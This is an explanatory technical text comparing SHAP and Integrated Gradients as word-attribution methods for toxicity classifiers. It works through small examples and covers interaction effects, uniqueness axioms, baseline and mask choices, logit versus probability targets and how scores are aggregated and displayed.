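Two simple functions show the difference. They come from no published source, but readers can check the arithmetic by hand. Let *x*₁ be 1 when "more" is present and 0 when it is masked, and define *x*₂ the same way for "on". One classifier computes *x*₁*x*₂ and the other *x*₁²*x*₂. Both give 1 when both words are present and 0 when either is masked, because squaring changes neither 0 nor 1.

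SHAP uses only those four scores. In either order, the second word to appear adds 1 and the first adds 0, so each word gets 1/2 in both classifiers.

Integrated Gradients also uses the values between 0 and 1. For *x*₁*x*₂, each word's gradient at point α on the path is α, which averages 1/2, the same score SHAP gives. For *x*₁²*x*₂, the gradient for "more" is 2*x*₁*x*₂, which is 2α² on the path and averages 2/3. The gradient for "on" is *x*₁², which is α² on the path and averages 1/3.

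| Classifier | SHAP: "more", "on" | Integrated Gradients: "more", "on" |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁*x*₂ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| *x*₁²*x*₂ | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |

If the square were replaced with a ninth power, Integrated Gradients would give "more" 0.9 and "on" 0.1, while SHAP would still split the credit evenly. Integrated Gradients is sparser in this example because of model behaviour that cannot be observed by masking words.

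Sundararajan and Najmi describe the two methods as paths on a square whose corners are the four masked versions of a two-token text. (With three tokens the square becomes a cube.) SHAP follows the edges from the empty corner to the full one, once for each order of adding the tokens, and averages the results. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. They also show that if each token is added in many small steps, and the steps of all the tokens come in random order, the SHAP paths concentrate around the diagonal, and for a smooth function the Shapley values approach those of Integrated Gradients. For *x*₁²*x*₂, the share of "more" is 1/2 when each word is added whole, 7/12 when it is added in two halves and 0.65 when it is added in ten parts, approaching a limit of 2/3.

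The difference between 1/2 and 2/3 doesn't help a moderator who wants to know what happens if "more" or "on" is removed from the comment, since both classifiers react identically. It may matter to a researcher who studies how the network combines embeddings. In a real classifier the difference could be large or small, because training adjusts the network only on actual texts and does little to control its behaviour between them.

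### Versions of SHAP that look inside the network

Lundberg and Lee list Deep SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT, among the versions of SHAP that are specific to a type of model. Deep SHAP treats a network as a chain of small components. It works out the Shapley values for each component separately, then passes the credit back from the output to the input, one component at a time. This is fast because the Shapley values of many components have a simple formula. Lundberg and Lee name linear components, max pooling (which keeps the largest of several values) and activation functions with one input. The attention layers of a model such as RoBERTa would need further rules, because they multiply computed vectors by one another, and that operation is not on the list.

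Unlike Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP depends on how the network is laid out. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the product of three inputs, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, where each input is 1 and each baseline is 0. Suppose the network multiplies *x*₁ by *x*₂, then multiplies the result by *x*₃. Deep SHAP starts from the output and splits the credit equally between *x*₃ and the product *x*₁*x*₂. It then splits the product's half equally between *x*₁ and *x*₂, so the three inputs get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, in the order *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃. If the network multiplies *x*₂ by *x*₃ first, they get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, even though both networks compute the same function. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values for the network as a whole both give each input 1/3, whichever multiplication comes first.

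The Partition explainer divided the credit for "piece of work" in the same proportions for a similar reason, because both it and Deep SHAP share credit within groups, and the grouping affects the result. The Partition explainer's groups come from a tree over the text, which the user can see and change, while Deep SHAP's come from the network.

The SHAP library implements Deep SHAP as DeepExplainer. It needs the network itself and a set of background examples, which replace the single baseline. The running time grows in proportion to the number of background examples. According to the documentation, 100 give a good estimate and 1,000 a very good one.

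### Expected gradients

Another method in the SHAP library is a version of Integrated Gradients. GradientExplainer runs expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, developed partly to avoid having to choose one baseline. It averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

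*D* is the collection of background examples, and α is now a random number between 0 and 1. The attributions add up to the score at the input minus the average score of the background examples. Like Integrated Gradients, the method satisfies implementation invariance.

Calculating a full integral for each baseline would take many gradient evaluations. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of a language model, did so for 128 baselines, using 512 points for most and 2,048 for five difficult ones. That required 73,216 gradient evaluations, not counting earlier runs and checks. Expected gradients avoids most of this computation by drawing a new baseline and a new point on the path for every sample. GradientExplainer takes 200 samples by default, regardless of the number of background examples. Its scores are random estimates, so tokens that contribute nothing on average can still get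 small nonzero scores, as they can when SHAP samples orders.

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with plain Integrated Gradients on 18 measures of whether a method finds the most important features. Expected gradients did better on 17, and their statistical test put the probability of such a result by chance at 0.00007. But the test treats the 18 measures as independent, although they all use the same synthetic data. Most of the margins were small, such as 3.731 against 3.667 on a measure where random scores got 0.033. The data were not text, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either method for comments.

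With a single background example, GradientExplainer estimates ordinary Integrated Gradients, but its output is labeled "SHAP values", which makes the similarity easy to miss. Its documentation describes Integrated Gradients values as "a bit different from SHAP values" and presents averaging over background examples as an adaptation to bring them closer. Captum's GradientShap is similar but adds random noise to the input. It approximates SHAP values only if the features are independent and their effects add up, and words in a sentence rarely meet either condition.

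| Method | What the user needs | Can attributions differ if all masked scores are equal? | Can they differ if the networks are equal on all inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP by sampled orders, Kernel SHAP or the Partition explainer | Scores for masked texts | No, apart from sampling error | No, apart from sampling error |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at the embeddings, one baseline | Yes | No |
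| Expected gradients | Gradients at the embeddings, background examples | Yes | No, apart from sampling error |
| Deep SHAP | The network's components, background examples | Yes | Yes |

A study that reports a difference between "SHAP" and Integrated Gradients may therefore be using any of several versions of SHAP. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares attribution methods on tabular data, uses the name SHAP for DeepExplainer with 200 background examples. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients need the network's internals in that comparison, but only SHAP depends on the network's layout. The results are weak evidence about a version of SHAP that masks words and uses only the model's output.

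## How does each method share credit among words that act together?

When several words have a joint effect on the classifier's score, SHAP divides that effect equally among them. Integrated Gradients may divide it unequally, depending on how the network combines their embeddings. Either method can produce the sparser attributions, and a few very small classifiers show when each does.

### Separating single effects from joint ones

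Masked scores mix the effects of single tokens with those of groups. The Möbius transform separates them:

$$a(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

As before, *v*(*T*) is the classifier's score when only the tokens in *T* are visible. The result, *a*(*S*), is what the group *S* adds beyond everything that smaller groups within it add. For one token, it is the token's score on its own minus the score of the fully masked text. For two tokens, it is

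$$a(\{1,2\})=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$$

The classifier scored "not good" at −1 with both words visible, +1 with only "good" visible, and 0 with only "not" visible or both words hidden. The single effects are therefore +1 for "good" and 0 for "not", and the interaction is −1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −2. These three effects add up to the phrase's score of −1. In this classifier, "not" has no effect by itself, but adding it to "good" changes the score from +1 to −1.

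Adding up *a*(*S*) for all the groups visible in a masked text gives that text's score, so the transform loses no information. The full list of effects is exactly what an attribution method has to divide among the words, but it is far too long to serve as an explanation, since a text of 20 tokens has 1,048,575 effects.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, extend the transform to inputs that vary smoothly, as embeddings do. They prove that it is the only full account of joint effects that meets four conditions:

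- The effects add up to the whole difference in score between input and baseline.
- An input that never changes the output takes part in no joint effect.
- If a group has no joint effect in one function, adding that function to another leaves the group's effect in the other unchanged.
- A group has no joint effect if its members change nothing while all other inputs stay at the baseline.

Because of the last condition, every effect depends on the baseline. The −2 for "not good" could change if the software hid words with a different placeholder.

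### Equal shares, or shares by exponent

In terms of these effects, the Shapley value has a short formula:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{a(S)}{|S|}$$

Each token gets its own single effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. The shares are equal because, when tokens are revealed in random order, the effect *a*(*S*) appears when the last member of *S* becomes visible, and every member is equally likely to be last. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn trace this observation to John Harsanyi's 1963 work. In "not good", "not" gets 0 − 2/2 = −1, as before, and "good" gets 1 − 2/2 = 0 because its half of the interaction cancels its single effect.

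The formula also doesn't depend on where the tokens are in the text. In the sentence about council meetings, suppose "liar" adds 3 on its own, "Nobody" adds nothing, and their interaction is −3. SHAP gives "liar" 1.5 and "Nobody" −1.5, whether 15 words separate them or none. Even the Partition explainer, which groups neighbouring tokens, splits a pair's interaction this way if it has enough evaluations, because either token is equally likely to be added first.

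Integrated Gradients uses a different rule. Take a function that multiplies powers of its inputs, with a baseline of zero:

$$F(x)=x_1^{m_1}x_2^{m_2}\cdots x_n^{m_n},\qquad \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=\frac{m_i}{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_n}\,F(x)$$

Let *m*<sub>i</sub> be the exponent of input *i* and *M* the sum of the exponents. At point α on the path, the gradient for input *i* times the input's total change along the path is *m*<sub>i</sub>α<sup>M−1</sup>*F*(*x*). The average of α<sup>M−1</sup> between 0 and 1 is 1/*M*, so input *i* receives a share *m*<sub>i</sub>/*M* of *F*(*x*). An input that enters the product twice therefore gets twice the share of an input that enters once, which is why "more" received 2/3 and "on" received 1/3 for *x*₁²*x*₂.

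*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) derives the same rule. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) finds that expected gradients applies this rule for each baseline and averages the results.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare the methods on the function *x*₁<sup>100</sup>*x*₂, with both inputs equal to 2. SHAP gives each input half of the output, while Integrated Gradients gives the first input 100/101 of it. They consider the Integrated Gradients split fairer, given how the function works, although setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero.

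Unequal exponents can arise in a language model's attention layer, where a token *i* draws information from another token *j*. The layer multiplies a vector computed from *i* by one computed from *j* to get a weight, then uses that weight to scale another vector computed from *j*. Without the step that normalises the weights, every such product has one factor from *i* and two from *j*. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients would give *j* two thirds of the product and *i* one third, while SHAP would give each half. This calculation applies to a simplified layer, and the normalisation and later layers of a real model make the shares much harder to predict.

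SHAP splits the credit for a single product of powers equally among its words, which is the most even split possible. It can therefore never be sparser than Integrated Gradients on such a function, the opposite of the pattern Dhara and Sheth describe. A real classifier adds up many products with different signs, and either method can then be sparser.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that the exponent rule is enough to define Integrated Gradients for a large class of smooth networks. They write the network as a Taylor series around the baseline, an infinite sum of products of powers, and require the attributions for the partial sums to approach those for the network as more terms are added. They assume that the series converges over the whole range of inputs, which is not always true. For the sigmoid around a logit of 0, it converges only for logits between about −3.14 and 3.14, so it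 doesn't converge for the comment with three insults, which had a logit of 6. Integrated Gradients still works for that comment, but you can't derive its scores by adding up the terms of that series.

### The Shapley value as a case of Integrated Gradients

There is an exact link between the two methods. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, showed how to turn a game with players who are either in or out into a smooth function. Applied to masked scores, his formula is

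$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}v(S)\prod_{j\in S}x_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-x_j)$$

If each token *j* is visible with probability *x*<sub>j</sub>, independently of the others, then *f* is the average score. When every *x*<sub>j</sub> is 0 or 1, *f* is just the score of that masked text. (Guillermo Owen also gave his name to the Owen value, which the Partition explainer computes, but that is a separate idea.)

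Now apply Integrated Gradients to *f*, moving every *x*<sub>j</sub> from 0 to 1. The gradient for token *i* is the average change in score when *i* becomes visible. At the point where every token is visible with probability *t*, the chance that exactly the tokens of *S* are visible among the others is

$$p_t(S)=t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-|S|-1}$$

For every coalition *S* that lacks *i*, the gradient contains the change *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) multiplied by this probability. The change doesn't depend on *t*, so only the probability needs integrating:

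$$\int_0^1 p_t(S)\,dt=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

This is the weight in the Shapley formula. Each input moves a distance of 1, so the Integrated Gradients score of token *i* for the function *f* is its Shapley value. The exponent rule gives the same result in fewer steps. When *f* is multiplied out, each token appears only to the first power, so Integrated Gradients divides every interaction equally among its tokens.

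For "not good", *f* is *g*(1 − 2*n*), where *g* stands for "good" and *n* for "not". The earlier hand calculation of Integrated Gradients used this formula, which is why the two methods agreed on the phrase. A network could instead compute *g*(1 − 2*n*²), which has the same four masked scores. SHAP would still give "good" 0 and "not" −1, but Integrated Gradients would give them 1/3 and −4/3, which are farther apart.

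*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) shows that the two methods agree for every baseline and input if, and only if, the function is the sum of two parts. In one part, no input is raised to a power above one, and the other adds up a separate function of each input. A plain weighted sum of words has this form. The methods can disagree once a sigmoid is applied to that sum, though they can still agree on particular texts. Both gave the three equal insults equal shares, for example, because the insults were interchangeable.

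The link also makes it easier to compare the contexts in which each method measures a token. At the halfway point, *t* = 1/2, SHAP uses texts in which a coin toss has decided whether each of the other tokens is wholly present or wholly hidden, while Integrated Gradients uses one input in which every token is at half strength. In a text of 20 tokens, SHAP's definition covers 524,288 combinations of the other 19, including those in which "not" is visible and "never" is hidden. Integrated Gradients covers only the straight line from no words to all words, along which the other tokens always increase together. SHAP's contexts are therefore, if anything, more varied, although in practice software samples only a few of them. This means that SHAP's ability to find trigger words doesn't come from measuring words in isolation.

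Some estimators use Owen's formula directly. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) describes the basic method, which is to choose a probability, make each feature visible with that probability, and record what one more feature adds. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use 11 evenly spaced probabilities for up to 20 features and 21 for more. Probabilities 0 and 1 need no sampling. At 0, a token's effect is what it adds to a fully masked text, and at 1, it is what the full text loses when that token is masked.

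Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, call the straight line a shortcut that may misjudge individual features. That is true if the Shapley value is the correct way to share credit, which is disputed. Their experiments used a maze simulation and images, so they don't show how much the shortcut matters for text.

### A weakest link and a ceiling

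The first example below comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. The ceiling and threshold examples after it aren't from a published source, but their arithmetic is short enough to check by hand. All use a baseline of zero.

Suppose a classifier's score is min(*x*₁, *x*₂), where *x*₁ = 1 is the strength of an insult and *x*₂ = 3 is the strength of a cue that it is aimed at a person. On the straight path from a baseline of 0, the first cue is always the weaker one, so only its gradient differs from 0, and Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. Hiding either cue brings the score to 0, so SHAP gives each of them 1/2. The Integrated Gradients result is sparser, but Sundararajan and colleagues regard a preference for either result as somewhat subjective.

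A ceiling on the score can have a similar effect. Suppose either of two insults is enough for the highest score, although the first is twice as strong:

$$F(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;2x_1+x_2),\qquad x_1=x_2=1$$

The Integrated Gradients path reaches the ceiling a third of the way along. Until then, the gradients for the two insults are 2 and 1, and afterwards both are 0, so the insults get 2/3 and 1/3. SHAP adds whole words, and either insult alone is enough to reach the ceiling. Whichever comes first therefore adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2 when SHAP averages over both orders.

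Which method is sparser depends on the ceiling. If the highest possible score is 2, the first insult alone still reaches it, but the second alone reaches only 1. The Shapley values are then 3/2 and 1/2, or 75% and 25% of the total. Integrated Gradients still divides the total in the ratio 2 to 1, or about 67% and 33%, so SHAP is now sparser.

### One strong word and several weak ones

A steep threshold produces the pattern that Dhara and Sheth describe. Suppose a classifier adds up 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃, and its score rises quickly but smoothly from 0 to 1 as the sum passes 2.5. With all three words present, the sum is 5. The first word alone is enough to pass the threshold, but the other two together are not, so SHAP gives the first word 1 and the others 0.

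For Integrated Gradients, the gradients differ from 0 only during the jump. There, the gradient for the first word is three times as large as the gradient for either of the others, so the scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Moving the threshold doesn't change them, but it does change the Shapley values:

| Threshold | Words needed to pass it | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any one word | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
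| 1.5 | the first, or both others | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 2.5 | the first | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 3.5 | the first and one other | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 4.5 | all three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |

SHAP is sparser than Integrated Gradients for the three middle thresholds and more spread out for the lowest and the highest. Over all five, the first word's Shapley values average exactly 0.6, the same as its Integrated Gradients score. So neither method is sparser for thresholds in general. SHAP is sparsest when one word is enough to settle the decision and the others, even together, are not.

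Real classifiers have gentler slopes. Suppose the logit of the fully masked text is −5, an insult adds 6, and two milder words add 2 each, bringing the logit to 5. If the methods explain the probability, SHAP gives the insult about 80% of the credit and each milder word about 10%, while Integrated Gradients gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. If they explain the logit, where the words' effects add up, both methods give 60%, 20% and 20%. The sigmoid causes the entire difference in sparsity in this classifier, so a researcher could remove that difference by explaining logits.

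Many openly toxic comments probably contain one insult that crosses the threshold by itself, so the threshold could be causing the reported pattern. It would also explain why the gap looks like a difference in sensitivity to context. If a comment has one strong word that adds 3 and twenty weak words that add 0.1 each, and the threshold is again 2.5, SHAP gives the strong word all the credit. Integrated Gradients gives it 60% and spreads the other 40% over the weak words. Yet removing all twenty weak words leaves the score at 1, and every interaction in the Möbius transform is zero. This classifier therefore uses no context at the level of whole words, so context can't be the reason Integrated Gradients spreads the credit so widely.

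The small scores carry some information about what the classifier would do near its threshold, although this comment is far from it. If the strong word had only half its strength, the weak words would push the sum from 1.5 to 3.5 and decide the outcome.

If this is the cause, the gap between the methods should be largest for comments with one open insult. It should shrink or reverse for comments that are toxic only because of how several words combine, as in the bottom row of the table. The gap should also be smaller for logits than for probabilities. Anyone with both methods' scores could check the first prediction by sorting the comments, for instance by whether the classifier still flags them when only the top word is visible.

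### What singles out each method

Both methods come with proofs that they are the only ones to meet certain requirements, or axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi compare them by this standard, for a version of SHAP that replaces hidden inputs with fixed baseline values. The two methods have these properties in common:

- Completeness, as defined earlier.
- Dummy: an input that the model ignores gets a score of 0.
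- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- Symmetry: inputs that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values and equal baselines get equal scores.
- Affine scale invariance: changing an input's unit or zero point, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the scores.

For continuous inputs, infinitely many methods satisfy the first four axioms, so proving uniqueness requires more. Sundararajan and Najmi add two from cost-sharing theory.

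Demand monotonicity requires that if raising an input can never lower the model's output, raising it must never lower its attribution. SHAP with a fixed baseline meets this requirement, and Integrated Gradients does not. In the weakest-link example, when the second cue stays at 3 and the first rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the first cue's Integrated Gradients score falls from 2.9 to 0, because the second cue is now weaker and gets all the credit. The first cue's Shapley value rises from 1.45 to 1.5.

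Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the inputs when a model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, the function (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ has inputs of 5 and 1 and an output of 216. Integrated Gradients divides the output into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while SHAP divides it into 170 and 46. Together with affine scale invariance, proportionality explains why the last column of the threshold table never changes. The weights 3, 1 and 1 act like inputs of different sizes, and the shares stay proportional to them wherever the threshold is.

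According to Sundararajan and Najmi, SHAP with a fixed baseline is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. They also find that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies the first four axioms and proportionality. Both results require minor technical conditions.

### Repairs to the proofs

Several of the uniqueness proofs had gaps. Lundberg and Lee claimed that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and that symmetry follows from these three properties. Sundararajan and Najmi show that symmetry doesn't follow, using a rule that reveals the inputs in one fixed order and credits each with the change it makes to the output. For "not good" in reading order, this rule gives "not" 0 and "good" −1, the reverse of the Shapley values. It has all three properties, so the theorem holds only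 if symmetry is also required. Adding that requirement is a small change, since few people would want the credit to depend on an arbitrary order.

The proofs for Integrated Gradients needed more work. Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

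The first uniqueness claim was carried over from cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand grows and nobody pays a negative share. A classifier's score, however, can fall as an input increases, and its attributions can be negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give counterexamples to uniqueness claims that rely on the cost-sharing results. In one, a path that doubles back on itself gives two inputs scores of −2/3 and 5/3, even though the function never decreases in either input.

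*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) sets out the repaired results, adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no attribution may be negative if the output never falls along any path that moves every input steadily towards its final value. Only methods that average over such paths satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy. These methods include Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a fixed baseline.

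The second claim failed for a different reason. Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas pointed out in 2021 that symmetry only restricts inputs with equal values and equal baselines, so a path may run straight in those cases and bend in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule out such paths by adding affine scale invariance, which forces the path to have the same shape for all inputs. Integrated Gradients is then the only method that uses a single path without doubling back. The single-path requirement excludes SHAP, which averages over many paths, and their main argument for this requirement is that a single path takes less computation.

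They also restore the result based on proportionality by adding non-decreasing positivity to its conditions. But they admit that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. It seems right to divide a fund's profit between two investors according to how much money each put in, but two words in a comment are not amounts of the same thing.

Demand monotonicity doesn't fit words much better, because it compares an input's attributions at different strengths, and a word like "damn" is either in a comment or not. Neither axiom specifies how many tokens should get credit or how much context should count, so the uniqueness theorems are no reason to expect one method to be sparser or more sensitive to context. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, because no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property and the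 same may be true of attribution methods.

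## How do baselines, masks and other settings change the picture?

The uniqueness theorems apply only after someone has chosen a baseline and a score to explain. Users and software developers also decide how to combine the values for a token's embedding dimensions, what to do with special tokens and how to display the result. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are therefore each a family of procedures, and these choices can make either one appear to credit a few words or many.

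### The baseline for Integrated Gradients

Suppose a classifier's logit is a sum in which an insult adds 4 and every ordinary word adds 0. If the baseline token also adds 0, both methods give the insult all the credit. But if the baseline token adds −1, because the classifier treats it as a weak sign that a comment is harmless, the insult gets 4 − (−1) = 5 and each ordinary word gets 1. The insult's share of the credit then falls to 56% in a five-token comment and 21% in a 20-token comment, although it is still the only word in the text that contributes to the logit.

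If a study used a neutral baseline token for SHAP and a slightly biased one for Integrated Gradients, Integrated Gradients would spread credit much more widely than SHAP on this classifier, entirely because the baselines differed.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the model's score at the baseline is near zero. The meaning of a near-zero score depends on whether it is a logit or a probability. A logit of 0 is a probability of 0.5, while a probability near 0 means the classifier rates the text as almost certainly not toxic. They defend the all-zero vector as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes a zero embedding the extreme case of an unimportant word.

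The main alternative baselines are the padding token, which software uses to make texts equally long, and the mask token, which models such as BERT learn to replace with a suitable word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, fed a model texts made only of padding tokens or only of mask tokens. With 100 tokens, the output was 1.12 for padding and 0.07 for masks. With a single token, it was about 1.4 for both, so the mask token was not neutral in very short texts.

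Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested baselines on classifiers whose most important token they knew. They added an artificial token that determined the label to some of the training texts, and confirmed that BERT had learned to rely on it. The table gives the percentage of test texts in which Integrated Gradients ranked that token first:

| Baseline and explained score | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) |
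|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector, logit | 29 | 59 | 41 |
| Zero vector, probability | 29 | 59 | 41 |
| Padding token, logit | 79 | 28 | 36 |
| Padding token, probability | 81 | 21 | 16 |
| Mask token, logit | 71 | 99 | 69 |
| Mask token, probability | 48 | 80 | 27–28 |

The mask token with logits was the most reliable combination, but padding did better on short reviews. Each result comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 16% and 69% on the Wikipedia comments is large. *HCDIR* (2023), a study of hateful comments, used the weakest of these combinations, padding with probabilities, though its own classifier may have responded differently.

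Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, also favours the mask token as the baseline. He hid the top-scoring 20% of tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For BERT on short film reviews, it fell by 0.345 when Integrated Gradients used the mask baseline and by 0.235 when it used padding. On long reviews, the drops were 0.302 and 0.117.

But Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, found the opposite for a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. The mask baseline did slightly but consistently worst in their deletion tests, while zero, padding and the average of all embeddings did about equally well. They chose zero, mainly because it usually gave the output closest to 0. The two models do different tasks, and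 further training without the mask token can change how a model responds to it, so a baseline that works for one classifier may not work as well for another.

### What SHAP puts in place of hidden words

SHAP has the same problem with its replacement tokens. In the additive example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give exactly the same scores if SHAP's replacement token is also the baseline token for Integrated Gradients.

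Deleting words avoids the need to choose a replacement token, but it shortens the text and puts distant words next to each other. Bastings and colleagues compared deletion with different replacement tokens in LIME, which masks random sets of words much as Kernel SHAP does. On average, LIME found the artificial tokens that determined the label less reliably with deletion than with replacement. The unknown-word token usually worked better than the mask token. In short reviews where two tokens had to appear together to determine the label, LIME found 88% of them with the unknown-word token and 62% with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is likely because the unknown-word token appears when BERT is trained on the classification task, but the mask token doesn't. These results are for LIME, so they only hint at how SHAP would behave.

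The SHAP library can also replace a run of hidden tokens with a single mask token, which can create interactions that the classifier doesn't have. Suppose a text has two neutral words, and each mask token adds −1 to the logit. With one mask per word, the logit goes from −2 to −1 to 0 as the words appear, so each word adds 1. With merged masks, the logit is −1 whether one or both words are hidden. The first word to appear then adds nothing and the second adds 1, so the words seem to have an effect only together.

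Replacing hidden words with samples from a language model gives more natural sentences and comes closer to the conditional expectation in Lundberg and Lee's definition. But it can also give credit to words that don't affect the classifier's score. Suppose a classifier scores a phrase 1 if it contains an insult and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the other words. When both words of "absolute idiot" are hidden, the language model fills the second position with an insult 10% of the time. When only "idiot" is hidden, it does so 50% of the time. The average score is then 0.1 with both words hidden, 0.5 with only "absolute" visible, and 1 whenever "idiot" is visible. SHAP therefore gives "idiot" 0.7 and "absolute" 0.2. With a neutral mask token, it would give them 1 and 0.

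Giving "absolute" a credit of 0.2 is reasonable if credit should reflect the word's value as evidence that an insult follows, but it is a mistake if credit should reflect the effect of deleting the word from the comment, because the score would not change.

### Logit or probability

Explaining a probability can make SHAP sparser, as the threshold examples showed. It can also make Integrated Gradients sparser. Consider two words that are equally strong when masked, but whose effects build up differently along the path:

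$$\text{logit}=5x_1+5x_2^4$$

Both inputs go from 0 to 1, so the logit rises from 0 to 10 and the probability from 0.5 to almost 1. If SHAP and Integrated Gradients explain the logit, both methods give each word 5. If they explain the probability, SHAP gives each word 0.25, but Integrated Gradients gives the first word 0.443 and the second 0.057.

The second word loses most of its credit because the probability has almost stopped rising by the time that word has much effect. The probability passes 0.9 about 41% of the way along the path, when the first word has added about 2 to the logit and the second only 0.14.

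When a classifier is confident and the baseline is neutral, Integrated Gradients on probabilities therefore gets most of its credit from the part of the path nearest the baseline, where the input least resembles the actual comment. This may be part of why probabilities did so much worse than logits in Bastings and colleagues' tests with the mask baseline.

Saturation also makes the number of integration steps matter more. In the two-word example, the first word's exact share is 89%. Ten steps give 87%, with a completeness gap of about 12%. A single step, taken at the full text, gives 20% and reverses the ranking. In the tests on BERT, using 1,000 steps instead of 100 helped noticeably only with probabilities and when the label depended on two tokens appearing together. Aghababaei and colleagues found almost no change in their deletion tests above 50 steps, although the completeness gap kept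 shrinking until about 300.

### From embedding dimensions to a picture

Integrated Gradients gives each of a token's embedding dimensions a score. Some studies combine these scores by taking their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) instead of their sum, so the token's score is never negative.

Suppose Integrated Gradients gives an insult scores of 2 and 1 on two embedding dimensions, and gives each of ten ordinary words scores of 1 and −1. If each word's scores are summed, the insult gets 3 and the ordinary words get 0. If the norm is used instead, the insult gets 2.24 and each ordinary word gets 1.41, so the insult's share of the total drops from 100% to 14%. SHAP gives each token one signed number, so it doesn't need to combine scores across dimensions. Comparing SHAP values with Integrated Gradients norms would therefore make Integrated Gradients appear to spread credit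 more widely, even if its summed scores matched SHAP's values on every token.

Norms can still be good at finding important tokens. When Bastings and colleagues used plain gradients on BERT, norms ranked the artificial token first in 99% of the Wikipedia comments, while the average over dimensions did so in about 41%. They did not compare norms and sums for Integrated Gradients. (For Integrated Gradients, an average gives the same shares as a sum, because it divides every token's total by the same number.)

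Integrated Gradients can also give credit to the special tokens that RoBERTa adds at the start and end of each text, if the baseline changes them. Aghababaei and colleagues kept these tokens the same in the baseline and the text, so the tokens score zero and the words' scores add up to the whole difference in output between the two. If the special tokens receive credit but are left out of the display, the visible scores no longer add up to that difference.

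Rare words raise a similar question, because the tokenizer splits them. RoBERTa splits "unmotivated" into three tokens, and Aghababaei and colleagues added the tokens' scores to get one score for the word. If an insult is split into three tokens with equal scores, it looks like three moderately important tokens before the scores are added and one very important word afterward.

To make the scores easier to read, they then zeroed every score whose sign disagreed with the overall rating, combined words that belong together grammatically, such as "not lazy", and hid everything below the average. This is reasonable for a display, but a reader who saw only the final picture would think Integrated Gradients credits far fewer words than it does.

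### Inputs unlike any real text

Both methods rely on off-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the model's training data. SHAP uses broken sentences, revealing the tokens in random order. Each token is equally likely to come at any position in that order, so for a 20-token comment, half the weight falls on contexts in which at most nine of the other 19 tokens are visible. A classifier trained on whole comments may respond oddly to "[mask] [mask] your [mask] job", and SHAP treats that response as information about the words.

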